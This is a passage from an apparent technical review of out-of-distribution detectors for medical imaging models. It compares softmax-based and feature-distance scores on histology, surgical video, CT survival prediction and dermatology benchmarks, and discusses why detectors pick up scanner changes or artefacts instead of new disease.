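On medical images, maximum softmax probability is barely better than chance, and energy is slightly worse. ViM, Residual and Mahalanobis distance all reach about 80%. With only one run per classifier, the gaps between these three are too small to rank them.

Gutbrod and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of OOD images that pass, but the values they list appear to give the share of familiar images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. Every histology value is a multiple of 1/251, and there are 251 familiar test crops. The surgery and brain values likewise match counts of 427 and 181 familiar images.

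On that reading, even the better detectors are far from usable at a threshold that catches 95% of near-OOD images. At that threshold, ViM would raise false alarms on about half of a hospital's ordinary images, and maximum softmax probability would do so on about 92%.

MDSEns is an apparent exception, with only 12% false alarms. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading because its histology results suggest that it mainly detects changes in scanner or staining.

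The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Mahalanobis distance beats maximum softmax probability by 43 percentage points on brain scans (96.2% to 53.5%) and by 26 points on surgical frames (76.5% to 50.2%), but by only 7 points on histology. Without the brain scans, the case for feature-distance scores would be much weaker. Nearest-neighbour distance, for example, reaches 97.7% on brain scans but only 55.4% on surgical frames.

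The ranking of scores also changes within a benchmark. On the surgical far-OOD images, ODIN reaches 71.8%, ViM 55.3% and Mahalanobis distance 51.5%. ViM and Mahalanobis distance do better on unfamiliar instruments than on bowel polyps and eye surgery, even though the instruments are supposed to be the harder case. The tuning on near-OOD images may partly explain this. The result also suggests that how far an image seems to a person to be from the training data can differ a lot from its distance in the network's features.

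ODIN averaged only 54.23% on near-OOD images in OpenMIBOOD, although it had performed best on chest X-rays in Berger and colleagues' 2021 study. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the low average, because ODIN's settings were chosen on near-OOD images. But neither result refutes the other, because OpenMIBOOD contains no chest X-rays and uses different networks. Testing ODIN on both sets of images with the same kind of network would show which difference matters. Until that is done, ODIN's success on one X-ray dataset is weak evidence for using it on another kind of medical image.

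### How far do the two rankings disagree?

The five scores with the highest averages on medical images are MDSEns, ViM, Residual, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance. All five rank 19th or lower out of 24 on ImageNet's near-OOD images. SCALE has the highest AUROC there but comes tenth on medical images.

The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they rank the methods identically and −1 if they rank them in exactly the reverse order. For the near-OOD averages of all 24 methods, it is about −0.47. Without the five methods that lead on the medical benchmark, it is 0.02. The ImageNet ranking is therefore misleading about those five methods and almost useless for choosing among the other nineteen. Many methods score within a point or two of each other, so another training run could change both correlations somewhat.

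Gutbrod and colleagues think ViM comes closest to working on both medical images and photographs. Of their four best medical methods, it is the only one that does reasonably well on photographs, probably because it combines features and logits. But its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet is about four points lower than that of maximum softmax probability. Using ViM for both domains would give up some performance on photographs to avoid a much larger loss on medical images.

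### Do low pixel variance and few classes explain the difference?

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest two causes. First, medical images vary less than photographs. The standard deviation of pixel intensity is 0.148 in their histology images and 0.149 in their surgical frames, compared with 0.226 in ImageNet. Second, medical classifiers usually have few classes, whereas the ImageNet classifier has 1,000. Both could make the features of familiar images form compact groups, and distance from a compact group is a more reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar than distance from a scattered one.

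These explanations are conjectures, and Gutbrod and colleagues leave the precise reasons to future research. They did not vary either factor while holding the rest constant. The medical and ImageNet tests also differ in their networks, training set sizes and methods of choosing near-OOD images.

Pixel variance is the less convincing of the two. Before a histology or surgical image enters the network, the software subtracts the dataset's average intensity and divides by its standard deviation. This removes overall differences in contrast, so raw pixel variance can matter only as a rough sign that the images have less varied content. Histology and surgery also have almost identical pixel variance, yet Mahalanobis distance outperforms maximum softmax probability by nearly four times as much on surgery as on histology.

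A small number of classes isn't enough by itself to put Mahalanobis distance ahead either. Berger and colleagues' X-ray classifiers had only two classes each, but Mahalanobis distance did worse than maximum softmax probability in one of their tests. Mahalanobis distance also came out ahead in some 2026 tests on ImageNet near-OOD sets, so its poor result there doesn't follow from having 1,000 classes of photographs.

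An experiment on photographs alone could test the two suggestions separately. Researchers could train classifiers with 2, 10 and 100 classes, using the same network design and total number of training images. For each number of classes, they would build one training set from closely related subjects, such as breeds of dog, and another from unrelated ones, such as dogs, bridges and cups. They would train each classifier several times and compare Mahalanobis distance with maximum softmax probability.

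If the number of classes is the cause, Mahalanobis distance should improve relative to other scores as that number falls, regardless of what the photographs show. It should do better on the dog breeds than on the mixed subjects at every number of classes if varied content is the cause. It would be hard to find OOD photographs that are equally near to every training set, because an unseen breed of dog is much closer to a set of dog breeds than an unseen household object is to a set of dogs, bridges and cups.

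If neither factor made a difference, the next explanation to check would be the OOD images themselves. Most of the medical near-OOD datasets come from other hospitals or equipment, so a detector can score well by detecting the change of source, without detecting anything new about the disease.

### When the network predicts survival instead of a class

All the medical tests so far used classifiers. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same detectors work on networks that predict how long a patient will survive. They used CT scans taken between 2005 and 2017 of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Their networks divide the time after treatment into eight intervals and estimate the risk of death, or of the cancer returning, in each one.

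The covariate shifts come from the scanner's settings. In one test, the slices are 2 mm thick in the training scans and 2.5 mm thick in the OOD scans. Other tests change the pixel spacing, the exposure time or the current in the X-ray tube. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of four settings and four outcomes, and tested each network on 100 in-distribution and 100 OOD scans.

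The changes could greatly reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured it with the concordance index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the network assigns a higher risk to the patient whose event comes first. Guessing would give 0.5. When the exposure time changed, the index fell from 0.89 to 0.59 for predictions of whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body. But when the slice thickness changed, the index for predictions of overall survival stayed almost the same, at 0.66.

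The detectors designed for classification scored near or below chance (50%). Averaged over the four settings, energy had an AUROC of 41% to 45%, depending on the outcome, and maximum softmax probability had 50% to 55%. With only 100 scans in each group, a detector that ranked scans at random would usually score between 42% and 58% on a single test. Energy scored below that range for overall survival when the exposure time changed, at 38.1%, which suggests that it was ranking the scans backwards.

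Zhao and colleagues trace this reversal to the meaning of the logits. In a classifier, a large logit is evidence for a class, so images with large logits score as familiar under energy. In their survival network, logits describe risk over time. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes the logits for those intervals towards large negative values. On shifted scans the network tends to predict a higher risk, which moves the logits up towards zero. The shifted scans then score as more familiar than the training scans. A plot of the average logits under changed exposure time supports this account for overall survival.

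Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative, HazardDev, which uses the hazard, or the chance that the event happens in a given interval if it has not happened before. The detector subtracts the training patients' average hazard from the new patient's hazard in each interval and adds up the differences. Its average AUROC is between 56% and 59% for the four outcomes, which is higher than the other methods' averages but still weak. Because the sum keeps its sign, a higher predicted risk always raises the out-of-distribution score. A patient with an ordinary scan and a very poor prognosis therefore gets a high score, while an unfamiliar scan that leads the network to predict an unusually low risk gets a low one.

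A shift that is easy to detect may not harm predictions. Across the 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the correlation between HazardDev's detection performance and the loss of accuracy was only 0.26. Zhao and colleagues did not include a feature-distance score in their comparison, so it cannot show whether Mahalanobis distance would have detected the changed scanner settings more reliably.

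## What do detectors pick up on histology and tissue slides?

On stained slides, detectors can respond strongly to how a laboratory prepared and scanned the tissue, and much less to a new tumour type prepared and scanned the same way. The clearest evidence comes from OpenMIBOOD's histology benchmark, because some of its unfamiliar slides share a scanner and laboratory with the training slides. In two 2026 studies, on mouse liver and colorectal tissue, feature-distance scores did better on new kinds of tissue, though neither study tested a new tumour type.

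### What varies in a stained slide

To make a slide, a technician cuts a very thin section of tissue and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs it. Every step affects the pixel values. Thicker sections and longer staining give darker colours, and scanners differ in sharpness and in how they render colour. In the MIDOG images that Gutbrod and colleagues used for training, the average intensities of red, green and blue are 0.71, 0.50 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new scanner can shift all three averages at once, regardless of what the tissue contains.

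Detectors can also respond to normal variation in healthy tissue. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that healthy mouse liver looks denser and pinker when its cells store little glycogen, the body's reserve of sugar. Their detector rated this tissue as more anomalous than ordinary liver, and did the same for healthy cells squashed against the edge of the section.

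A new disease may change a small image less than any of these changes do. Pathologists recognize many tumours by how the cells are arranged over a wide area, which a crop around a single cell doesn't show. The cell itself may reveal little about the tumour, because chromosomes condense in much the same way in dividing cells from different tumours. An unfamiliar lesion can also resemble a known one. For example, Graf and colleagues note that apoptosis, the orderly death of single cells, looks somewhat like cell division and like necrosis (uncontrolled cell death) when it affects only one cell.

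### MIDOG, domain by domain

MIDOG's slides are divided into ten groups called domains. Gutbrod and colleagues trained their classifier on slides from domain 1a, which gave them 451 crops of dividing cells and 724 of lookalikes. For the third class, "neither", they moved the cropping window 100 pixels to the right of each marked cell and discarded any crop that overlapped another marked cell, which left 1,153. All three labels describe the contents of a 50-by-50-pixel crop, so training does not reward the network for recording which tumour the crop came from.

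The other nine domains differ from 1a in tumour type, in scanner or staining, or in both, and some of the tumours come from dogs. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of the 24 methods.

| Domain | Tumour type | Scanner or staining | MDSEns | Residual | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Same | Changed | 98.56 | 57.87 | 56.89 | 56.72 | 51.71 |
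| 1c | Same | Changed | 99.82 | 62.65 | 60.31 | 59.21 | 55.02 |
| 2 | New | Changed | 99.56 | 72.56 | 68.94 | 66.62 | 56.70 |
| 3 | New | Changed | 99.71 | 72.15 | 68.20 | 70.41 | 58.86 |
| 4 | New | Changed | 99.68 | 67.57 | 65.60 | 63.45 | 56.01 |
| 5 | New | No apparent change | 71.50 | 64.48 | 63.67 | 63.25 | 60.16 |
| 6a | New | Changed | 98.95 | 65.21 | 62.64 | 59.22 | 54.09 |
| 6b | New | Changed | 99.71 | 63.56 | 60.96 | 57.82 | 51.80 |
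| 7 | New | No apparent change | 73.78 | 54.89 | 52.45 | 50.62 | 53.71 |
| Average of 2 to 7 | | | 91.84 | 65.78 | 63.21 | 61.63 | 55.90 |

Averaged over domains 2 to 7, which make up the near-OOD test, every method except MDSEns scores between 51.5% and 65.8%. Feature-distance scores do better than maximum softmax probability, but both perform poorly. Residual, the second-best method, puts about a third of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar crops in the wrong order. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar crops, Mahalanobis distance would also flag about 84% of the familiar ones, and maximum softmax probability about 92%.

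The two families also overlap. ODIN, which starts from the softmax probabilities, averages 61.37%, almost the same as nearest-neighbour distance.

The same network does react to larger changes. On the far-OOD crops, which have a different stain, maximum softmax probability reaches 80.91% and Mahalanobis distance 90.91%.

### Why does MDSEns score 91.84%?

MDSEns, the Mahalanobis score that combines many layers of the network, does well on average, but its performance varies widely between domains. Gutbrod and colleagues report that it scores 98.95% at separating the training domain from domain 6a, which has a tumour from another species, scanned on different equipment at a different institution. It scores only 71.50% on domain 5, which has a new tumour type but the same species, scanner and institution as the training domain.

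Species changes along with the scanner in that comparison, so it isn't conclusive on its own. Domains 1b and 1c are a better check because they have the same tumour type as the training slides and differ mainly in the scanner. MDSEns still scores 98.56% and 99.82% on them. The score is about the same in domains 2, 3, 4, 6a and 6b, where both the tumour type and the scanner are new.

The difference is even larger in the benchmark's FPR@95 values. By that measure, a threshold that catches 95% of the crops from domain 2 would also flag 3 of the 251 familiar test crops, while a threshold that catches 95% of the crops from domain 5 would flag 211.

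Gutbrod and colleagues therefore mark the MDSEns results as "potentially misleading". They conclude that MDSEns scores well largely because it picks up covariate shifts, which tend to be stronger than semantic shifts in their datasets, and they attribute this sensitivity to its use of early layers. They also cite earlier work in which simple comparisons of pixel intensity did about as well as methods that use deeper layers.

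The tuning probably adds to the effect, because it set the layer weights using OOD examples from the validation slides of domains 2 to 7. Of those 32 slides, 23 come from domains where the scanner or staining also changed, according to Gutbrod and colleagues' list. Tuning MDSEns only on domains 5 and 7 might shift weight to later layers, and would show whether any combination of layers can reliably detect a new tumour.

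Data augmentation during training may explain why the last layer alone is so much less sensitive to the scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues trained the histology network with TrivialAugment Wide, which randomly alters the training images, including their brightness, contrast and colour. This teaches a network to give the same label when the colours shift, so its last layer may retain little information about those shifts. Mahalanobis distance on that layer averages 58.60% on the scanner changes in domains 1b and 1c, compared with 99.19% for MDSEns.

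MDSEns could still be useful for flagging images from new equipment, but its average of 91.84% does not show how much weaker it is at detecting an unfamiliar tumour in images from the old scanner.

MDSEns nevertheless has the highest AUROC of all 24 methods on domains 5 and 7, seven and fourteen points above the next best. Early layers may pick up something about the new tumours, such as the size or density of their nuclei. Or the slides may differ in ways that aren't apparent, for instance because the laboratory stained them in a different year. Comparing the training slides with slides of the same tumour that the laboratory stained at another time would help distinguish between these explanations.

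### Does the distance advantage survive without a new scanner?

The same split raises a question about the ordinary feature-distance scores. The next table averages the near-OOD domains in two groups.

| Score | New tumour, changed scanner or staining (2, 3, 4, 6a, 6b) | New tumour, no apparent change (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 68.2 | 59.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 65.3 | 58.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 63.5 | 56.9 |
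| ODIN | 63.4 | 56.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.5 | 56.9 |

Mahalanobis distance scores about ten points higher than maximum softmax probability in the first group and about one point higher in the second. Nearest-neighbour distance also scores higher in the first group, but not in the second. Apart from MDSEns, all the methods in the benchmark average between 54% and 60% on domains 5 and 7, so choosing among them makes little difference there.

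Much of the advantage of distance on histology may therefore come from detecting changes in acquisition, as it does for MDSEns, though the effect is weaker. The evidence is limited because the second group has only two domains and the 251 familiar crops come from only five slides. Even if every crop were independent, chance could move a single AUROC near 50% by three or four points in either direction. Crops from the same slide are not independent, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

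The tumours also differ between the two groups, and those in domains 5 and 7 may have cells that look more like those in the training slides. To rule this out, a laboratory could scan the same glass slides of one new tumour type on both the familiar scanner and another one. Any difference in detection would then be due to the scanner.

### Unknown damage in mouse liver

Graf and colleagues used slides from a single scanner model and got much better results from Mahalanobis distance. Their system screens mouse livers for damage caused by candidate drugs. They used 742 slides from 44 preclinical studies, all with the same two stains, and tested on studies that had contributed no slides to training.

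A veterinary pathologist outlined regions of healthy tissue and of common lesions, such as fat droplets, scarring and inflammation. Graf and colleagues adapted DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, to assign one of these labels to each pixel, and trained it with five random seeds. They kept apoptosis and artifacts, such as dirt, blur and folded tissue, out of training to serve as unknown anomalies. They treat apoptosis as near-OOD and the artifacts as far-OOD.

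The detector modifies the usual Mahalanobis score in several ways. It averages each pixel's features over overlapping crops of the slide and scales feature vectors to the same length before computing distances. It measures the distance to the mean of the network's predicted class, even if another class is nearer. It also uses a separate threshold for each class. Healthy tissue makes up about three quarters of the labeled training pixels, so its scores mostly determine any single threshold that accepts 99% of all pixels. Pixels from known lesions often lie further from their class mean, so such a threshold rejects many of them.

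With one shared threshold, the system flagged 28.08% of known-lesion pixels as unknown. Class-specific thresholds cut this to 3.64% but raised the share of unknown pixels labeled as a known lesion from 0.69% to 10.51%. Graf and colleagues accept this increase because known lesions are likely to be more common than unknowns in practice, and a pathologist would examine both.

They count a miss only when the system labels an abnormal pixel as healthy, so an unknown lesion mistaken for scarring doesn't count. The table gives the results with class-specific thresholds, as percentages averaged over the five runs.

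| Score | Misses, averaged over types of anomaly | Unknown anomalies labeled healthy | Healthy tissue labeled abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Energy | 2.38 | 20.69 | 0.28 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.32 | 30.05 | 0.33 |

Energy had the second-lowest miss rate of the seven scores compared. The class-specific thresholds explain very little of the gap, because Mahalanobis distance had a miss rate of 0.20% with a shared threshold. The original Mahalanobis score also did about as well as the version with a modified distance calculation.

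Some of the gap comes from how Graf and colleagues set the thresholds. They used a validation set with no unknown anomalies, where a very lenient threshold for energy looked best. When they instead chose the threshold with the lowest combined error for each method on the test set, energy's miss rate fell to 0.66%, but its false alarm rate rose to 0.88%. Nobody could choose a threshold this way in practice, but it makes the comparison fairer to energy, and Mahalanobis distance still had fewer errors of both kinds.

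### Did the system recognize apoptosis as new?

Graf and colleagues report one error rate for apoptosis and artifacts together. The test set has about 160,000 pixels of apoptosis and 900,000 of artifacts, so artifacts account for about 85% of the unknown pixels. A detector could therefore do well on the combined figure by finding dirt and folded tissue.

The system mislabeled about 1,200 of the 1.06 million pixels as healthy, an error rate of 0.11%. Even if all of these showed apoptosis, they would make up less than 1% of the apoptosis pixels, so the low miss rate isn't just a result of artifacts being easy to detect.

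It is harder to tell whether the system treated apoptosis as something new. It labeled 10.51% of the unknown pixels, or about 111,000, as known lesions. If most of those showed apoptosis, the system could have mistaken up to 70% of the apoptosis pixels for a known lesion, such as necrosis or cell division. That would still alert a pathologist, but it would be a failure of OOD detection. A pathologist did confirm that the system correctly flagged several apoptotic cells that nobody had labeled beforehand.

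The training task may help explain why Mahalanobis distance did so much better here than on MIDOG's domains 5 and 7. The liver network was trained to distinguish many tissue states, so its features had to capture the tissue's appearance, while the MIDOG network was trained only to recognize dividing cells. This remains a guess, because the studies also differ in their pretrained models, amount of training data, and anomalies.

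The distance can also trigger false alarms. In a separate toxicology study, the system flagged some healthy liver in the low-dose group as unknown because its cells had run out of glycogen, a state that was rare in the training data. Graf and colleagues don't regard this as an error, since the tissue did differ from the training tissue, but a pathologist looking for drug damage might. On six slides from untreated animals, most false alarms lay along the edge of the tissue or covered only a fraction of a cell nucleus.

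### From photographs to colorectal tissue

A detector that works well on photographs may not work well on tissue, even when the network stays the same. In *SABRE* (August 2026), Wisell and Sekeh tested this with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and with other networks of the same kind. They compared detectors on photographs and stained tissue without changing each network. In OpenMIBOOD's comparison with ImageNet, by contrast, both the networks and the images differed.

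For photographs, the familiar images came from 100 ImageNet classes, and one of the OOD sets was iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures. The tissue images came from NCT-CRC, a set of patches from colorectal slides. The familiar classes were fat, muscle, normal bowel lining, tumour, and the connective tissue around tumours. Debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) and mucus were held out as unfamiliar. Each test compared 250 familiar images with 250 unfamiliar ones, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The table gives AUROC in percent, first for iNaturalist and then for colorectal tissue.

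| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.9 / 29.9 | 98.5 / 43.6 | 93.1 / 79.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 95.8 / 49.3 | 98.9 / 60.4 | 94.6 / 86.3 |
| SigLIP | 95.7 / 65.3 | 99.3 / 60.9 | 95.8 / 84.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 95.5 / 56.6 | 99.3 / 69.5 | 95.4 / 81.2 |

Energy was the best of these three scores on photographs for every network, but Mahalanobis distance was the best on tissue. With CLIP ViT-B/16, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of about 30% on tissue, well below the 50% expected by chance, because confidence was usually higher for unfamiliar tissue than for familiar tissue. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to about 70%, but knowing to reverse it would have required labeled examples of unfamiliar tissue.

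Mahalanobis distance outperformed the softmax-based scores on all four general networks in the table, but the reversal occurred mostly with CLIP ViT-B/16. With the other three, maximum softmax probability was at chance or somewhat above it. Wisell and Sekeh's statement that the same pattern recurs with every network is therefore true of the first result but mostly not of the reversal. The gap between Mahalanobis distance and the softmax-based scores was smaller still with BiomedCLIP, a related network trained on biomedical images and captions.

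The weak softmax results may also reflect CLIP's vocabulary. The appendix of *SABRE* describes the logits in one place as coming from an output layer trained on the familiar classes, and in another as coming from a comparison of each image with an encoded class name, such as "cancer-associated stroma". If the second description is right, a network trained on few pathology terms would produce poor logits, and the softmax results would apply less directly to a classifier trained on tissue.

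### What do held-out tissue classes test?

Holding out classes from a single dataset removes some of the acquisition differences that complicate MIDOG. *Know Your Space* (2022) does this with MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized medical image sets that includes PathMNIST and TissueMNIST. It trains on some classes of a set and treats the rest as unfamiliar. It tests images from the other sets separately, as changes of modality, so that good results on them aren't mixed with poor results on new classes.

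PathMNIST is a reduced version of the colorectal images that Wisell and Sekeh used, so their result is a useful guide to what detectors can achieve on the larger originals. TissueMNIST shows kidney cells under a different kind of microscopy, so the colorectal results can't replace a test on it.

*Know Your Space* also trains a detector on full-size colorectal patches and treats breast tissue from five medical centres as a semantic shift. Because the breast images come from different laboratories as well as a different organ, success on them could again come from differences in staining or scanning.

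Even a held-out class from the same dataset can be easy to detect. Mucus is pale and has few cells, while a patch of lymphocytes is crowded with dark nuclei, so both look quite different from muscle or fat. An AUROC of 80% on such classes doesn't imply that the detector would flag a rare tumour among common ones.

Two further tests by Wisell and Sekeh show how fragile the colorectal result is. In the first, they used images of the same eight tissue classes from other patients, scanned and stained differently. The change affected familiar and unfamiliar images alike, so detecting it couldn't help separate them. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell by five to nine points for the three general networks they tested this way, and with CLIP ViT-B/16 it fell from 79.6% to 70.8%. In MIDOG, by contrast, only the unfamiliar images came from a different scanner, which made the unfamiliar tumours easier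 to detect.

The second test used stomach tissue from an unrelated source. Mahalanobis distance scored between 50% and 54% with all four general networks, and most of the other detectors were also close to chance. Wisell and Sekeh treat the results on this set as a limit of their detectors. The results might also mean that the colorectal set has some peculiarity that makes its held-out classes easier to find.

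### Choosing a detector with labeled tissue

SABRE itself is a system for choosing among nine detectors, five of them existing scores and four new ones that combine distance with an automatically written caption. One language model picks up to three detectors for each image, and another summarizes their results. The system weights each detector by its performance on 150 labeled images from the new setting. If A is a detector's AUROC on those images, written as a fraction, its weight is

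w = max(0, 2A − 1).

An AUROC of 0.74 gives a weight of 0.48, and a detector at or below chance gets no weight at all.

On colorectal tissue with CLIP ViT-B/16, SABRE reached an AUROC of 76.3%. Picking detectors at random and applying the same weights gave 76.6%, so the language model's choices did not improve accuracy. The weights mattered much more, raising the AUROC for all nine detectors combined from 68.6% with equal averaging to 78.7%. The best single detector reached 79.9%, so anyone with the labeled images might do just as well by testing each detector on them and keeping the one that scores highest.

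Those labeled images include the unfamiliar classes the system later has to detect. A laboratory could collect labeled images of debris or mucus, which turn up on ordinary slides. But it would have no examples of a tumour it has never seen, so it could not test for that tumour whether a detector ranks images backwards.

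## Why can a feature-distance score beat a softmax-based score, and when does it lose?

Softmax-based scores assume that a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar images. This assumption often fails on medical images, so the scores often perform at or below chance there. A feature-distance score can do better mainly because it doesn't need this assumption. But it can miss an image whose differences barely show in the layer where the distance is measured, and it is usually worse than a softmax-based score at separating the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones.

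### When confidence rises on unfamiliar images

In the surgical part of OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier on six instruments used in human gallbladder operations, including a grasper, and tested it on EndoSeg18, a set of frames from kidney operations on pigs with robotic instruments. The classifier's average confidence was 79.07% when it labeled a familiar frame "Grasper" and 94.04% when it gave an EndoSeg18 frame the same label. The nine detectors that use only the classifier's outputs averaged an AUROC of 33.71% on EndoSeg18, far below chance.

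In a two-dimensional plot of the features, most EndoSeg18 frames lie near the Grasper class. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to use this label for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. The average for familiar frames may also be unreliable, because their one test operation has only 40 frames showing a grasper.

The earlier two-feature example shows how a softmax score can rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than real class members. Its classes are centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and confidence depends only on how far x₁ is from zero. Suppose unfamiliar images are centred on (4, 3), with the same spread as a class. They usually have a higher x₁, the feature that marks class 2, than real class 2 images do, so the classifier is usually more confident about them. Maximum softmax probability then has an AUROC of about 8%, compared with about 98%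 for Mahalanobis distance, which grows as x₁ moves away from the nearest class centre in either direction and also includes the difference along x₂.

Anthony and Kamnitsas give two reasons why this can happen in real networks. First, a network may learn to associate a pattern of brightness with a diagnosis, and an unrelated object may happen to produce the same pattern. Second, they cite a proof that many common networks become highly confident far from their training data. These networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Far enough out in any direction, the networks' logits change linearly, so the gaps between them usually keep growing.

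The direction of the error depends on the unfamiliar images, so reversing the score would not solve the problem. The table gives AUROC in percent for the three near-OOD sets in the surgical benchmark.

| Unfamiliar frames | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery, other instruments (Cholec80) | 61.67 | 60.77 | 58.27 | 64.17 |
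| Bowel surgery, other instruments (EndoSeg15) | 54.20 | 45.38 | 76.37 | 61.22 |
| Kidney surgery on pigs, robotic instruments (EndoSeg18) | 34.61 | 14.38 | 94.81 | 40.92 |

The 26-point average lead of Mahalanobis distance over maximum softmax probability comes entirely from the two sets that show a different operation. On Cholec80, where the operation is the same but the instruments are new, Mahalanobis distance is three points behind. With only one training run, that gap is weak evidence that Mahalanobis distance is worse here, but the result shows no advantage for it either.

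Nearest-neighbour distance also fails on EndoSeg18, so measuring distance isn't enough by itself. Mahalanobis distance and Residual, which scores 95.46% on EndoSeg18, give extra weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary, but nearest-neighbour distance does not. The pig frames therefore probably resemble graspers in the directions where the training features vary most and stand out only where they vary little.

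A score's ranking can also be reversed because the familiar test images are unusual. On frames with moderate smoke, maximum softmax probability scores 23.77% and Mahalanobis distance 38.25%. The familiar test frames all come from one operation that the network had never seen, but it had trained on clear frames from four of the five operations in the smoky set, so it is not surprising that both scores rate the smoky frames as more familiar. Some of the reversal on EndoSeg18 may have the same cause.

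### Rulers on skin and annotations on ultrasound

In their 2024 study, Anthony and Kamnitsas tested the assumption about confidence using artefacts already present in the images. They sorted skin photographs by whether a ruler was visible, and breast ultrasound images by whether someone had added annotations. They trained classifiers on the images without these artefacts and used the 478 images with them as OOD data. The skin classifier separates moles from other lesions, and the ultrasound classifier separates normal, benign and malignant images.

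They copied each of the 478 images and covered the artefact in the copy with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. They avoided generative models, which might have introduced a new artefact or changed the correct diagnosis. Any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions should then come from the artefact or from traces of the editing.

In some pairs, the artefact (a ruler or an annotation) made the classifier as confident as it is on familiar images. It changed some diagnoses from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct, although it carries no information about the disease.

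Anthony and Kamnitsas then compared 16 detectors on two network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16, with five training runs each. They also tested failure detection, where AUROC measures how well a detector's score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

| Images and network | OOD detection, maximum softmax | OOD detection, Mahalanobis | Failure detection, maximum softmax | Failure detection, Mahalanobis |
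|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 52.7 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 |

In all four cases, Mahalanobis distance is better at detecting the artefacts, by 20 to 28 points, while maximum softmax probability is better at detecting wrong diagnoses. The softmax score's lead on wrong diagnoses is 10 to 14 points on ultrasound but only two points on skin images with ResNet18. That two-point lead could easily be chance, because there are only about 140 held-out familiar images. Neither score is good at detecting wrong diagnoses, since 66% is much closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

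Feature-based scores don't always beat those computed from the logits. One feature-based method, which compares correlations between features, detected rulers with an AUROC of only 53.6% on ResNet18. DICE, which recalculates the logits using only the most important weights in the output layer, reached 68.5% after tuning on OOD images.

### Why can an unusual image still get the right label?

Mahalanobis distance counts unusual features whether or not they affect the diagnosis, so a ruler beside a mole can raise the score even when the mole is in full view. In the two-feature example, suppose the image at (2, 6) shows a known tumour next to a ruler, and x₂ responds only to the ruler. Its squared distance is 36, yet the classifier labels it correctly. An ordinary image at (0.2, 0.5) has a squared distance of only 3.49, but it lies between the classes and has a 31% chance of being mislabeled.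 Distance therefore flags the image with the ruler, while low softmax confidence flags the one more likely to be mislabeled.

Recent work on photographs supports this finding. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that feature-based OOD detectors consistently do worse than maximum softmax probability at predicting classifier errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites three other studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did poorly at this task.

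But distance can detect errors better when the shift itself causes them. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline damaged lung tissue on CT scans. The network often outlined the damage badly on 70 test scans from two other collections. Mahalanobis distance separated these scans from familiar ones with an AUROC of 96%, compared with 61% for maximum softmax probability and 31% for energy. At the threshold they used, only Mahalanobis distance flagged the badly outlined scans from the other collections.

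Even there, the distance score failed in both ways that the two-feature example predicts. It flagged unfamiliar scans that the network had outlined well because the damage was easy to see. It also accepted familiar-looking scans that the network had outlined badly, some of which had very small lesions. These results concern outlining rather than classification, so they don't contradict the ruler experiment. They suggest that a hospital needs to know how much a given shift harms accuracy before treating distance as a warning of error.

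### Two filters in a row

Because the two scores fail in different ways, Anthony and Kamnitsas combined them. They first tried each score alone as a filter on the VGG16 classifiers, with thresholds based on familiar images. Filtering by softmax made the remaining predictions more accurate but left almost the same proportion of images with artefacts. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed more of those images, but the remaining predictions were sometimes less accurate than with no filter.

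Among the images with artefacts that the softmax filter accepted, a larger share were diagnosed correctly only because the artefact was present. These count as successes in failure detection. But if an artefact such as a ruler became common beside a different kind of lesion, relying on it could produce wrong diagnoses.

With both filters in place, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on artefacts, but the system rejected more images.

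If each threshold accepts 75% of familiar images, using both rejects between 25% and 50% of them, depending on how much the rejections overlap. If the rejections are independent, a clinician would have to read about 44 of every 100 familiar images. However, the description of the thresholds is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that each threshold is set at the 75th percentile and everything below it is removed, which would reject at least three quarters of familiar images.

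Shin and Kim combine the scores into one number instead. They remove the 512 main directions from an image's features and measure the distance from what is left to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. They convert this distance and the softmax probability to percentile scores, sᵣ and sₘ, in which a high value marks a typical image. The combined score is

S = w · log(sₘ) + (1 − w) · log(sᵣ),

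with the weight w chosen on familiar images alone. By their main measure, it matched or beat maximum softmax probability in 382 of 385 tests on shifted photographs.

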